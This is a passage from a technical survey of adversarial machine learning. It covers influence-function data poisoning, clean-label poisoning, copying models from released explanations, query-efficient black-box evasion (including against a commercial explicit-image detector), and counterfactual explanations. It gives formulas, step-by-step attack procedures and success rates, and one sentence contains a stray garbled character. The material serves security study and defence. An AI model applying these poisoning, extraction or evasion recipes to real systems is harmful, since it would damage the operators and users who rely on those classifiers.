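The ranking tells an attacker which images matter to the prediction but not how to alter them. For that, Koh and Liang asked what would happen if an image x became x + δ. This amounts to taking a weight of 1/n away from the old image and giving it to the new one. Adding the two shifts gives

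Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(θ̂, x + δ, y) − ∇L(θ̂, x, y)]

For a small δ, the difference in brackets is about Bδ. Here B = ∇ₓ∇L is the mixed derivative, a table with one row for each parameter and one column for each pixel value. The effect on the target is then

change in the target's loss ≈ a · δ, where a = −(1/n) v H⁻¹ B

with v written as a row. The list a has one signed number for each pixel value of the training image. It does for a training image what the input gradient of the loss does for a test image.

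Of its three factors, the target's gradient v shows which parameter changes would raise the loss on the target image. The mixed derivative B shows how changing each pixel of the training image alters that image's effect on the parameters.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. A pull on the parameters moves them very little in a direction where the training loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other examples would rise quickly, and much further in a direction where the loss is almost flat. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equal pulls shift the parameters 400 times as far in the second.

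Leaving out the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, gives misleading results. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

### A worked example with three points

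Suppose a model predicts y = θx, and training fits θ by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The best value is

θ = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 2) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

The loss for each point is ½(θx − y)², and its derivative with respect to θ is (θx − y)x. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 6/3 = 2. The mixed derivative with respect to θ and x is 2θx − y, which equals 4/3, 8/3 and 1/3 for the three points. Dividing these values by nH = 6 and changing the sign gives the predicted change in θ per unit increase in each point's x.

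| Point | Predicted change in θ if removed | Actual change if removed | Predicted change in θ per unit change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| (2, 2) | +0.11 | +0.33 | −0.44 |
| (1, 2) | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.06 |

An attacker who wants to lower the model's output would alter the second point. Moving it from x = 2 to x = 2.1 should change θ by −0.044, and refitting the model gives a change of −0.043. For a test input x = 3, the output falls from 3.50 to 3.37. If the system accepts anything above 3.4, the attacker has changed its decision from accept to reject without altering the test input or any y value.

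The approximation is less accurate for a larger move. When the second point moves by a whole unit, to x = 3, the formula gives a change in θ of −0.44, but the actual change is −0.35. The formula extrapolates linearly from the slope at the starting point, but the true relationship is curved.

The table also shows why an attacker should not just choose the training example with the most influence. The third point has the largest estimated effect if removed, but it is the worst one to alter. Its large error gives it a strong effect on θ, but changing its x value hardly changes that effect. (The estimate for removing the second point is far too low, because removing one of only three points is not a small change and this point supplies two-thirds of the Hessian.) A published ranking of influential training images would therefore help an attacker less than a ranking by mixed derivative, which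 few readers of an explanation would request.

### Making the calculation affordable

With one parameter, inverting the Hessian means dividing by 2. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided doing either because they needed only the matrix's effect on a single list of numbers.

*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) had shown how to multiply a Hessian H by a vector u with about as much computation as one gradient takes. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction u, and a program can compute that rate without building H.

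Such products are enough to find s = H⁻¹v. One method starts from a guess and improves it until Hs equals v. Another, which Koh and Liang found much faster, repeats

s ← v + s − Hs

and estimates Hs each time from one randomly chosen training example. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the values of s are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. The procedure works if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. On a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, 50,000 of these cheap steps gave accurate estimates.

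The attacker needs to find s only once for each target and model. After that, the ordinary influence of any training image takes one more gradient and a multiplication. The direction for altering its pixels comes from

a = −(1/n) ∇ₓ [ s · ∇L(θ̂, x, y) ]

The expression in square brackets is a single number that depends on the training image, so a is an input gradient. Backpropagation can compute it much as it computes a saliency map, with the training image's influence on the target replacing the category score.

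### What the influence view added

Koh and Liang call their attack mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones, and the formulas support this. When Mei and Zhu apply their method to logistic regression, a standard classifier with a convex loss, they invert the Hessian of the training objective and multiply the inverse by the same mixed derivative. The only other factor is the gradient of the attacker's objective. Choosing the loss on one target image as that objective gives v.

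The direction of attack was therefore not new, but Koh and Liang showed that the同 calculation used to explain where a prediction came from also gives this direction, and that the calculation was practical for a neural network. The formula with the difference in brackets also covers replacements that have no gradient, such as a different word in a sentence, because it shifts weight gradually from the old example to the new one. Koh and Liang did not test attacks of that kind.

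Biggio and colleagues had degraded a classifier with a visibly odd, mislabelled digit. Koh and Liang instead tried to change one chosen prediction, using correctly labelled training images with alterations that nobody could see. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration that invisible changes to training images could change a chosen prediction of an otherwise highly accurate neural network.

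### The dog-versus-fish experiment

Koh and Liang took Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer learned to use these to tell dogs from fish. They trained that layer on 900 pictures of each animal. They chose two very different animals so that any error would be stark. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

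The influence scores showed that, surprisingly, some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs that the model represented very differently from the fish. An attacker who chose images by eye would probably have missed them.

For each target image, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute a, the influence of each pixel of the training image on the target's loss.
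2. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of a, as in the fast gradient sign method.
3. Pull any value that has moved too far back within the permitted range.
4. Retrain the last layer on the altered data and start again.

After 100 rounds, altering one of the 1,800 training images had reversed the prediction on 335 of the 591 targets, or 57 per cent. Altering two images per target reversed 77 per cent of the predictions, and altering ten, or about 0.6 per cent of the training data, reversed all but one. These figures combine separate attacks, each using its own altered training set to change the prediction on one target.

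A separate test targeted 30 images together, all pictures of the first author's dog in various poses and places. The attack raised their average loss, and one altered training image reversed the predictions on 16 of them. This is closer to what a real attacker might want, since someone trying to hide a particular object or person can rarely predict the exact photograph the system will see.

Repeating the step and recalculating the gradient seems to have made the attack much more effective. An earlier draft by Koh and Liang reported a one-step version that changed each pixel by at most one level out of 255. With one altered training image, it reversed only 20 of 592 predictions. It needed 18 altered images per target to reverse 54 per cent and 36 to reverse 87 per cent. The draft's attack also differed in how it limited and combined the changes, so repetition may not account for the whole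 gap. Still, the gap is consistent with the three-point example, where the slope is reliable only near the point where the attacker calculates it.

The final version requires each altered image to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original. Taken literally, every pixel value still rounds to the same whole number, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the attack. The attacker would have to deliver the image in a format with finer gradations or alter it after loading. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the limit differently, as two levels out of 255, which would survive saving. The change is invisible under either limit, but the limit affects whether an image posted on the web could carry the attack.

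### Why such small changes worked

Koh and Liang observed that the successful attacks changed the images far more in the network's features than in their pixels. In pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its category, but in features they moved by about the corresponding average distance. The frozen layers had amplified the change, as they do for an adversarial example at test time. A defender who examines the features might therefore detect an altered image that looks normal, although the experiment did not try this.

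The attack also tended to push the training image in a direction in which the other training images vary little, because of the inverse Hessian. If hardly any other images differ along some direction in feature space, training can change the last layer's weights in that direction to fit the altered image without harming performance on the others. This also changes the prediction for the target image. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grew, because there would be fewer such directions and each image would have a smaller weight, 1/n, in the training objective.

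Ambiguous or mislabelled training images were effective to alter. The training image that worked against the 30 dog pictures contained both a dog and a fish. The model gave the image's correct label a probability of 77 per cent, the lowest for any training image. The next lowest was 90 per cent.

Confidence matters here for the same reason as with test images. For a two-category model of this type, the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, appears in both the gradient of a training image's loss and its mixed derivative. This factor is 0.23 for the ambiguous picture and 0.01 for an image classified with 99 per cent confidence, so with everything else equal, changing the pixels of the second image has one twenty-third of the effect of the same change to the first. The effect also depends on the features of the image and its relation to the target.

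The same property makes influence scores useful for finding mislabelled examples, as Koh and Liang demonstrated on spam email. A developer who removes or corrects doubtful images also removes some of the attacker's best starting points.

### Influence as a measure of vulnerability

If a gives the direction of attack, its size estimates how much the attack could achieve. As with the input gradient, the greatest predicted rise in the target's loss under a per-pixel cap of ε is

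ε × the sum of the absolute values of a

Koh and Liang suggested the size of *a* as a measure of a model's exposure, but they did not test how well it predicts an attack's success. Like the size of an input gradient, it does not account for the margin. It is also a local estimate, and the difference between the one-step and repeated attacks suggests that a local estimate can be much too low.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tests related measures further. It links how much damage a test-time attack can do to the size of the victim model's input gradient, and extends the analysis to poisoning. In a network that distinguished two digits, stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated models, reduced both the size of the gradient and the errors under test-time attack.

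Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, looked for signs of vulnerability that a developer can compute without running an attack. They first showed why an average success rate is a poor guide. They tried to make a network misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other categories, using a newer poisoning method that altered 1 per cent of the training data. The average success rate was about 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the 900 combinations of picture and category succeeded in all eight trials, and 17 per cent succeeded in less than 40 per cent of trials.

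Their simplest indicator is how consistently a model classifies the target correctly during ordinary training, averaged over many runs. Attacks succeeded about 94 per cent of the time when consistency was low, but the rate fell as low as 47 per cent for some choices of wrong category when it was high. Another indicator, the poisoning distance, is the smallest single gradient step on the parameters that would make the model assign the target to the attacker's chosen category.

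The poisoning distance complements Koh and Liang's proposal. It measures how far the model has to move before the target's category changes, and the size of *a* measures how far one training image can move the model. An attack needs *a* to be large enough to cover the poisoning distance. A developer who knows only one of these quantities could easily misjudge the risk, for instance by worrying about an influential training image when the model classifies all of its targets by wide margins.

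### What the frozen layers and small dataset left untested

Freezing all but the last layer made the influence calculation unusually reliable, because training only that layer is a convex problem and the assumptions behind the derivation hold. When all the layers train, the loss can have many local minima, training may stop before reaching one, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Koh and Liang could still estimate influence in a small network of this kind by adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but researchers later disputed how accurate such estimates are in larger networks.

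The dataset also made the attack easier. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the last layer has 2,048 weights, while their version of the task had only 1,801 training examples, including the poisoned one. With fewer examples than weights, the layer can fit every training image perfectly. In terms of the Hessian, the other 1,800 images leave at least 248 directions in which only regularisation constrains the weights. An altered image with a component in one of those directions can shift the weights that way without affecting the fit to the other images.

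They attacked the same dog-versus-fish task without influence functions. For example, their method can start from a picture of a dog and adjust it until its features nearly match those of a target fish, while keeping its pixels close to the original. The attacker then adds the picture to the training set, correctly labelled as a dog. When the model learns that label, its decision boundary shifts so that the target fish also falls on the dog side. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets with one added image each, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

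The 100 and 57 per cent results come from different experiments, so the gap between them does not show that influence gives a poor direction. Shafahi and colleagues added a new picture instead of altering an existing one, and probably allowed larger changes. Even their stricter version, which limited the change in each pixel to two levels, may have been looser than the original experiment. Their result does show that the task is easy to attack without influence functions. *MetaPoison* (2020) supports this with a third method and a different, smaller network. One altered dog picture made that network misclassify each of the first ten target fish.

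Training every layer removed most of the attack's advantage. When Shafahi and colleagues tested it this way on a CIFAR-10 network, with a single poisoned frog image and a target aeroplane image, it failed. During retraining, the earlier layers changed until the network again represented the poisoned image as similar to other frogs, while the target remained grouped with other aeroplanes. When the earlier layers were frozen, one poisoned image had rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

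To make the attack work on the full network, they used 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each one, at 30 per cent opacity. The attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisoned images were frogs, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time for random targets and 70 per cent for those the model had classified with the least confidence. Blending at this opacity changes an image substantially, though the traces were hard to notice in some pictures.

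The influence attack also assumes that the attacker knows a lot about the victim's system. Computing the Hessian exactly requires the network and every other training image, because the Hessian is an average over the whole training set. The attacker must also be able to repeat the victim's training after each step. Shafahi and colleagues needed the network but not the training data. This is more realistic because many developers build their classifiers on the same few published networks, which an attacker can also download.

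## From 2018: What outsiders can do with a released explanation

Unlike Koh and Liang's attacker, many real attackers can only send images to a service and read its answers. If the service also returns explanations, they get more information. How much an explanation helps depends on what it contains and on what the attacker could have learned from the answers alone.

### Copying a linear model

Explanations help an outsider most when the model is linear. Suppose a model gives a three-pixel image the score 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are the pixels' brightnesses. An outsider who sees only scores can find the weights in three queries by lighting up one pixel at a time. If the model also returns the input gradient, a single query on any image gives all three weights, (0.5, −0.3, 0.1). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start from this case in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*.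 For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, they count 784 queries using scores alone and one using the gradient.

If the model converts its score into a probability p for one of two categories, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, where w is the list of weights. The attacker divides by p(1 − p) to recover w. An attacker who only wants an adversarial example can skip the division, because p(1 − p) is positive and so doesn't change the signs of the weights.

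This works only if the service returns signed numbers. A saliency map of absolute values would leave the attacker with 784 signs to find.

If the service reports precise scores, an outsider can estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time. This takes about 784 queries for an MNIST image and 150,528 for a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high. Releasing the gradient therefore gives outsiders information they could already get from the scores, but with far fewer queries.

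### Copying a network with one hidden layer

Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for a network of the form

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0), summed over h hidden units

Each hidden unit contributes nothing on one side of a flat boundary and a linear amount on the other. The whole function is linear between these boundaries, so its gradient jumps only where a unit switches on or off.

Take f(x) = 3 max(x₁, 0) − 2 max(x₂, 0). When both inputs are positive, the gradient is (3, −2). When x₂ turns negative, it becomes (3, 0). The difference, (0, −2), exposes the second unit's weights. The attack finds such jumps systematically:

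1. Choose a random line through the space of inputs and request the gradient at both ends of a long stretch of it.
2. Halve the stretch repeatedly, keeping a part where the gradients at the two ends differ, until it is short enough to contain a single jump. The difference between the gradients there is wᵢAᵢ, except that its sign may be reversed.
3. Continue along the line until all h units have turned up.
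4. Use the function's values at 2h further points to work out on which side of its boundary each unit is active.

With high probability, this produces an exact functional copy after a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of pixels. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. Each query that returns a score and a gradient supplies 785 numbers, so an attacker needs at least 100 queries. The attack comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum. An attacker who receives only a score from each query needs on the order of 78,500 queries.

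The theorem assumes that each Aᵢ has length 1, that no two are parallel, and that the Aᵢ are linearly independent. The first two assumptions don't limit which networks the theorem covers, because any network of this form can be rewritten to satisfy them. The third excludes networks with more hidden units than pixels. The procedure also needs exact gradients at points that the attacker chooses freely, most of which don't look like images. A service that accepts only ordinary image files and returns rounded explanations would be harder to copy this way.

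### Approximate copies of deeper networks

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the original. The surrogate's training loss penalised differences in the gradients as well as in the outputs:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ × (mismatch between the outputs of f and f̂)

Here f is the original, f̂ is the surrogate and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The comparison group used the same procedure with only the output term.

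Copying a small convolutional network for MNIST to 95 per cent accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. Copying the same design on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients helped less with larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, they cut the queries needed for 75 per cent accuracy by a factor of ten. They helped very little when the attacker guessed the wrong design and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

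Gradients were especially useful to an attacker who had no suitable images. When Milli and colleagues queried the MNIST network with random noise, 10 gradient queries produced a copy that was 84 per cent accurate, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one that was 71 per cent accurate.

Smoothing the explanations made almost no difference in these experiments, even with SmoothGrad tuned to produce the best-looking maps. Later evidence is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, an attack that trains a surrogate without real images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 81 per cent accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million. MEGEX also worked with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on two easier datasets, but less well on CIFAR-10. These methods may discard some detail that a harder task requires.

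### From a copy to an adversarial image

Once the outsider has a surrogate, they can use it to craft an adversarial image without querying the original model again. The attack works equally well on the original if the surrogate is an exact copy; otherwise, success depends on how closely the surrogate's gradients match the original's near the image.

Milli and colleagues measured the accuracy of their copies but did not test them in attacks. Accuracy doesn't fully predict how well a copy would work in an attack, because two networks can give the same answers and still have different gradients. Ordinary surrogates have this weakness, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, dismissed earlier attacks based on them as unreliable or needing too many queries. Training on released gradients should help, because the surrogate learns to match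 the gradients that the attack will use.

In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022), the attacker fine-tunes a surrogate until its predictions and explanations match those of the service, then uses the surrogate's gradient to create adversarial examples. The attacker has to know which explanation method the service uses, so that the surrogate can produce explanations of the same type.

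An attacker who wants to alter just one image may not need a surrogate model. If a service returns the signed gradient of the correct category's score, the attacker can move each pixel against the sign of its gradient to lower that score, request a new explanation for the altered image, and repeat.

### How many queries an explanation saves

Few studies compare black-box attacks on image classifiers with and without explanations while keeping everything else the same. The closest match is another attack by Quan and colleagues, which builds on a standard way to estimate gradients from scores. The attacker moves the image slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction u, measures the difference in the score, and averages over B directions:

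estimated gradient = average of u × [f(x + ru) − f(x − ru)] / 2r

where r is a small step size. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Its total variance is (n + 1)/B times the squared length of the true gradient, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 100 random directions, that is a factor of about 31. The attack can still succeed, because its steps only have to point partly the right way.

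If the service returns an explanation e, the attacker mixes it into every direction:

u = √λ × (random direction) + √(1 − λ) × e

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary attack. As λ falls, the attacker searches more along the explanation and the variance shrinks, reaching zero at λ = 0. This introduces bias if e points away from the true gradient, so the method suits explanations that closely resemble the gradient. With a gradient-based explanation, Quan and colleagues needed about a tenth as many queries for the same success rate.

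When the service returns only the explanation's absolute values, the attacker instead multiplies each part of the random direction by the value at that pixel. This concentrates the search on influential pixels, but the attacker still needs the scores to work out whether to brighten or darken them.

*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, a 2021 study, also compares attacks with and without guidance. Using explanations to choose which features to change lowered the attacked models' accuracy by a further 13.4 per cent on average. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the five models trained on CuckooTrace, a dataset whose features are either present or absent. Such a feature can change in only one way, so an attacker who knows which feature to change also knows how to change it, which is not true of pixels.

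Other reported successes provide less evidence of how much the explanation contributed. In *XSub*, Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) used SHAP explanations to attack image classifiers by replacing an image's most important pixel with the most important pixel from an image of another category. On CIFAR-10, a plain replacement caused an error in 10.3 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 79.6 per cent when they subtracted 100 times the original pixel's value, which can push the pixel far outside the range that an image file can store. They didn't test the same change on a randomly chosen pixel, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the explanation. They also compared their results with a 28.87 per cent success rate from another paper instead of running the rival attack under the same conditions.

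Query counts can also be misleading because some explanations take more computation than others. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a service may have to evaluate its model many times to answer one request for a LIME or SHAP explanation. An attacker who computed the same explanation without the service's help would need a separate query for each evaluation.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the category

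Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, used predictions and explanations for a different purpose. Their attack alters an image so that its explanation changes while the predicted category stays the same. It has four steps:

1. Submit the image and note the category with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of images in that category, choose one that the model classifies with very high confidence.
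3. Request its explanation and select the values with the highest positive scores, such as the top 10 per cent.
4. Blend those values into the same positions in the original image at a low weight α, between 3 and 15 per cent.

Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet pictures with ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a transformer classifier. They used saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. For comparison, they added random noise to the images. The table gives results for a weight of 6 per cent and the top 10 per cent of values. An explanation change of 100 per cent means that the total change in the scores equals the sum of their original absolute values.

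| Model and explanation | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B16, saliency map | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

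On ResNet-18, noise changed the explanations almost as much as the attack did, so most of the effect probably reflects explanations that shift under any small disturbance. With only the top 1 per cent of values, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation more than the attack did (21.8 per cent against 17.8 per cent). The attack was clearly stronger on ViT-B16, but the experiment still does not isolate the explanation's contribution, because it compared the attack with noise rather than with randomly selected values from the same second image.

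The attack is designed to keep the predicted category, and its small effect on confidence counts as a success, so none of this is evidence that explanations help an outsider cause misclassification. The attack threatens people who rely on the explanation itself, such as a doctor who checks which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) described a way to turn an image's explanation into any chosen map, using only explanations and output probabilities. Working without access to the model was therefore not new when Pesce and colleagues presented it as an advance on earlier attacks. Their attack is simpler, though, because it alters the image in one step.

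### What remains when a service withholds explanations

Oksuz and colleagues' survey covers 25 studies that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. It excludes ordinary adversarial examples, so it is relevant to copying the model, the first stage of a surrogate attack, but not to the final misclassification. It distinguishes explanations that the service releases from those that the attacker derives alone, which remain available if the service stops releasing its own. XaMEA, for example, uses attribution maps to copy image classifiers, and it kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to derive the maps.

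Attackers can also fool a classifier without using an explanation. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues used estimated gradients to make Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier, give a wrong answer of their choosing. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) fooled a commercial detector of sexual images by observing only its decisions.

Even so, reducing the number of queries can make an attack practical. Services may charge for each query, and a detector may alert its operator each time it recognises a prohibited image. The 2023 attack therefore uses more harmless queries to reduce the number that are flagged, which it cut by a factor of 2.2. A service that releases gradient-like explanations could lose some of the protection its query limits provide. Adding a little noise to the explanations may not be enough to prevent this, because in one attack that Oksuz and colleagues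 review, a simple disturbance changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

The most careful test of what an explanation adds used tabular data, not images. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the components of an earlier model-copying attack by Oksuz and colleagues, which uses LIME or SHAP to choose its next queries. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model type, choosing features by SHAP's ranking instead of at random lowered the copied model's agreement with the original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, well within the margin of error. LIME's ranking gave no reliable advantage either.

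LIME also reveals the ranges it divides each feature into, and using the edges of these ranges as query values raised agreement by up to 41 points. But by default those edges are quartiles of the background data, which attackers could estimate from their own examples. Where the edges had helped, the attackers' estimates worked about as well as the service's edges. With two further improvements to the choice of queries, an attack that used no explanations beat the original by 7 points on datasets with continuous features.

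The substitute was weaker when the attacker's examples covered only 35 to 40 per cent of the categories. In that case, the service's own edges gave 5.4 points more agreement, so withholding them offered some protection against a poorly informed attacker.

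## From 2019: Counterfactual, logical and concept-based explanations

An attacker who gets gradients or feature rankings from a service must still work out the altered image. A counterfactual explanation is already an altered input that the model classifies differently, so an attacker may be able to use it unchanged. Logical explanations contain no altered input, but unlike gradients and rankings, they can come with a guarantee. Attackers can use concept-based explanations to choose an object to add to the picture.

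### The shared optimisation problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. One of their examples, which Browne and Swift (2020) discuss in *Semantics and explanation*, is a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program solves

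minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d a measure of distance and t the category that the person wanted. An attacker who wants the model to answer t solves the same problem.

In practice, both kinds of program replace the condition with a penalty. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, set a popular version of each side by side:

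counterfactual: minimise (S(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′)

attack: minimise c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

Here S is the model's score, s is the score to reach, and ℓ is a loss that falls to zero once the category has changed. The numbers λ and c set the balance between changing the category and staying close to the original input.

Suppose a two-pixel image has the score 3a + 4b − 3.5, and its category changes when the score crosses zero. An image with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 scores −2.5. The shortest move to the boundary follows the weights (3, 4) and ends at a = b = 0.5. With Euclidean distance, both methods move the image in that direction, and their settings affect only how far. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods can give the same answer when the model is locally linear. For other settings, they bound the difference between the answers, and the bound is smaller for inputs near the boundary.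 Their experiments used tabular data on subjects such as lending and criminal justice, not images.

### Whether the two are the same object

Wachter and colleagues accepted that an adversarial example is a counterfactual under another name. They suggested that the two still differ in practice, because attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels while a good explanation changes few features. They also argued that an adversarial image could not occur in the real world.

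Browne and Swift reject both. An attack that changes a single pixel is as sparse as an explanation could be, and it can fool a network on most images, but people learn nothing from it. Adversarial images can also occur in the physical world, since they still work after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are computed identically and differ in what their features mean. For example, a person can understand a change in income but can do nothing with a change in one pixel's color.

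Freiesleben (2020) replies with a thought experiment in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. He imagines a classifier that is right about every image that has a correct answer. Its images still have counterfactuals, and the counterfactual for a picture of a 3 might be a similar-looking 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual should be the closest input assigned to another category, while an attacker needs only one that is close enough.

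He also doubts that they differ in whether the changed feature is meaningful. A loan applicant who gets a loan by falsely reporting two extra pets has changed a meaningful feature and still tricked the system.

The thought experiment settles a question of definition, but it depends on knowing the correct answer for the altered input. Researchers who verify neural networks usually define an adversarial example without reference to the correct answer, as any input within the perturbation bound that changes the prediction. By that definition, even Freiesleben's perfect classifier has adversarial examples if its inputs vary continuously, because it must switch categories somewhere. The two definitions agree in practice when the bound is too small for any permitted change to alter what the picture shows.

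Freiesleben's explanation of why the same search tends to produce errors on images is more useful to an attacker. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different categories are far apart. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions on such inputs are unreliable.

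### Adding plausibility

The usual remedy is a further condition. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, say outright that the plain objective yields an adversarial example, and they require the result to be a likely member of its new category:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t and q(x′ | t) ≥ κ

where q(x′ | t) is the probability density of x′ among real images of category t, and κ is a threshold. A 3 with imperceptible noise fails this test because it doesn't look like a 9. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same diagnosis: an adversarial image can meet the demands for closeness and a changed category, and fails only on plausibility.

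Nobody knows the true density of real images, so programs approximate it with a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic pictures. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and the program repeats

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z)), with the gradient taken with respect to z

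where η is the step size. By the chain rule, this gradient is the input gradient multiplied by a table of how each pixel responds to each number in z. The search still runs on the input gradient, but it can only make changes that the generator knows how to draw.

### Tests on image classifiers

Freiesleben uses handwritten digits to show the contrast between counterfactuals and attacks. His counterfactual changes the lower-left line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, so the image looks like the digit the classifier now outputs. His attack scatters dots around a 0, which the classifier then labels a 5. He imagines a postal service that pays €5 for every misdirected letter. Only the dotted 0 would earn an attacker this money, because the classifier gets that digit wrong.

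Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, ran an ordinary attack algorithm and changed only what it passed through. Run directly against a standard classifier, such an attack produces what looks like noise. Their method, ACE, puts a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise, in front of the classifier:

1. Add a little noise to the current image and let the diffusion model clean it up. For small pictures of faces, this took 5 steps of a 50-step process.
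2. Classify the cleaned image and compute the gradient of the loss for the desired category, back through the cleaning steps to the pixels.
3. Take a step of a repeated gradient attack, with a penalty for moving far from the original but no fixed bound, and go back to the start. ACE takes 50 such steps.
4. Find the regions that changed most, and restore the original picture everywhere else.

The cleaning removes the fine patterns that attacks normally rely on, so the search has to make changes that survive it. To change the prediction for "smile", the method alters the person's expression. It reached the desired category at least 95 per cent of the time on every dataset, without changing the classifier. A face-recognition network matched 99.9 per cent of the altered faces to the originals in the smile test and 99.6 per cent in the age test.

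A realistic counterfactual image can still reveal a classifier's error. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair becomes darker, and also when the person gains a beard. The first change is correct, but the second is wrong because a blond man with a beard is still blond. The bearded picture is a good counterfactual because it is plausible and the change is meaningful, and it is also an adversarial example because the classifier gets it wrong. It shows developers a flaw that an attacker could exploit by wearing a false beard, without editing the image.

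Adversarial perturbations can also be used to explain classifiers. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) penalised changes to a network's internal response to the image as well as to its pixels. The resulting perturbations were still invisible to a viewer, but they fell on the relevant objects and not the background, so their location is useful as an explanation.

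So neither plausibility nor meaning reliably separates explanations from attacks on images. The reliable test is whether the model misclassifies the altered image, which a person has to judge by looking at it. Realistic counterfactuals can also fail to match the classifier's actual decision logic, as *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns. A generator that does not produce noise hides the classifier's sensitivity to noise, which an attacker limited to small perturbations would exploit.

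### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation shows why a model predicts a particular category by identifying a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed. A contrastive explanation shows why the model doesn't predict another category. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define it as a minimal set of features that can be changed, with all others held fixed, to give a different category.

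"Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped, not that no smaller set exists.

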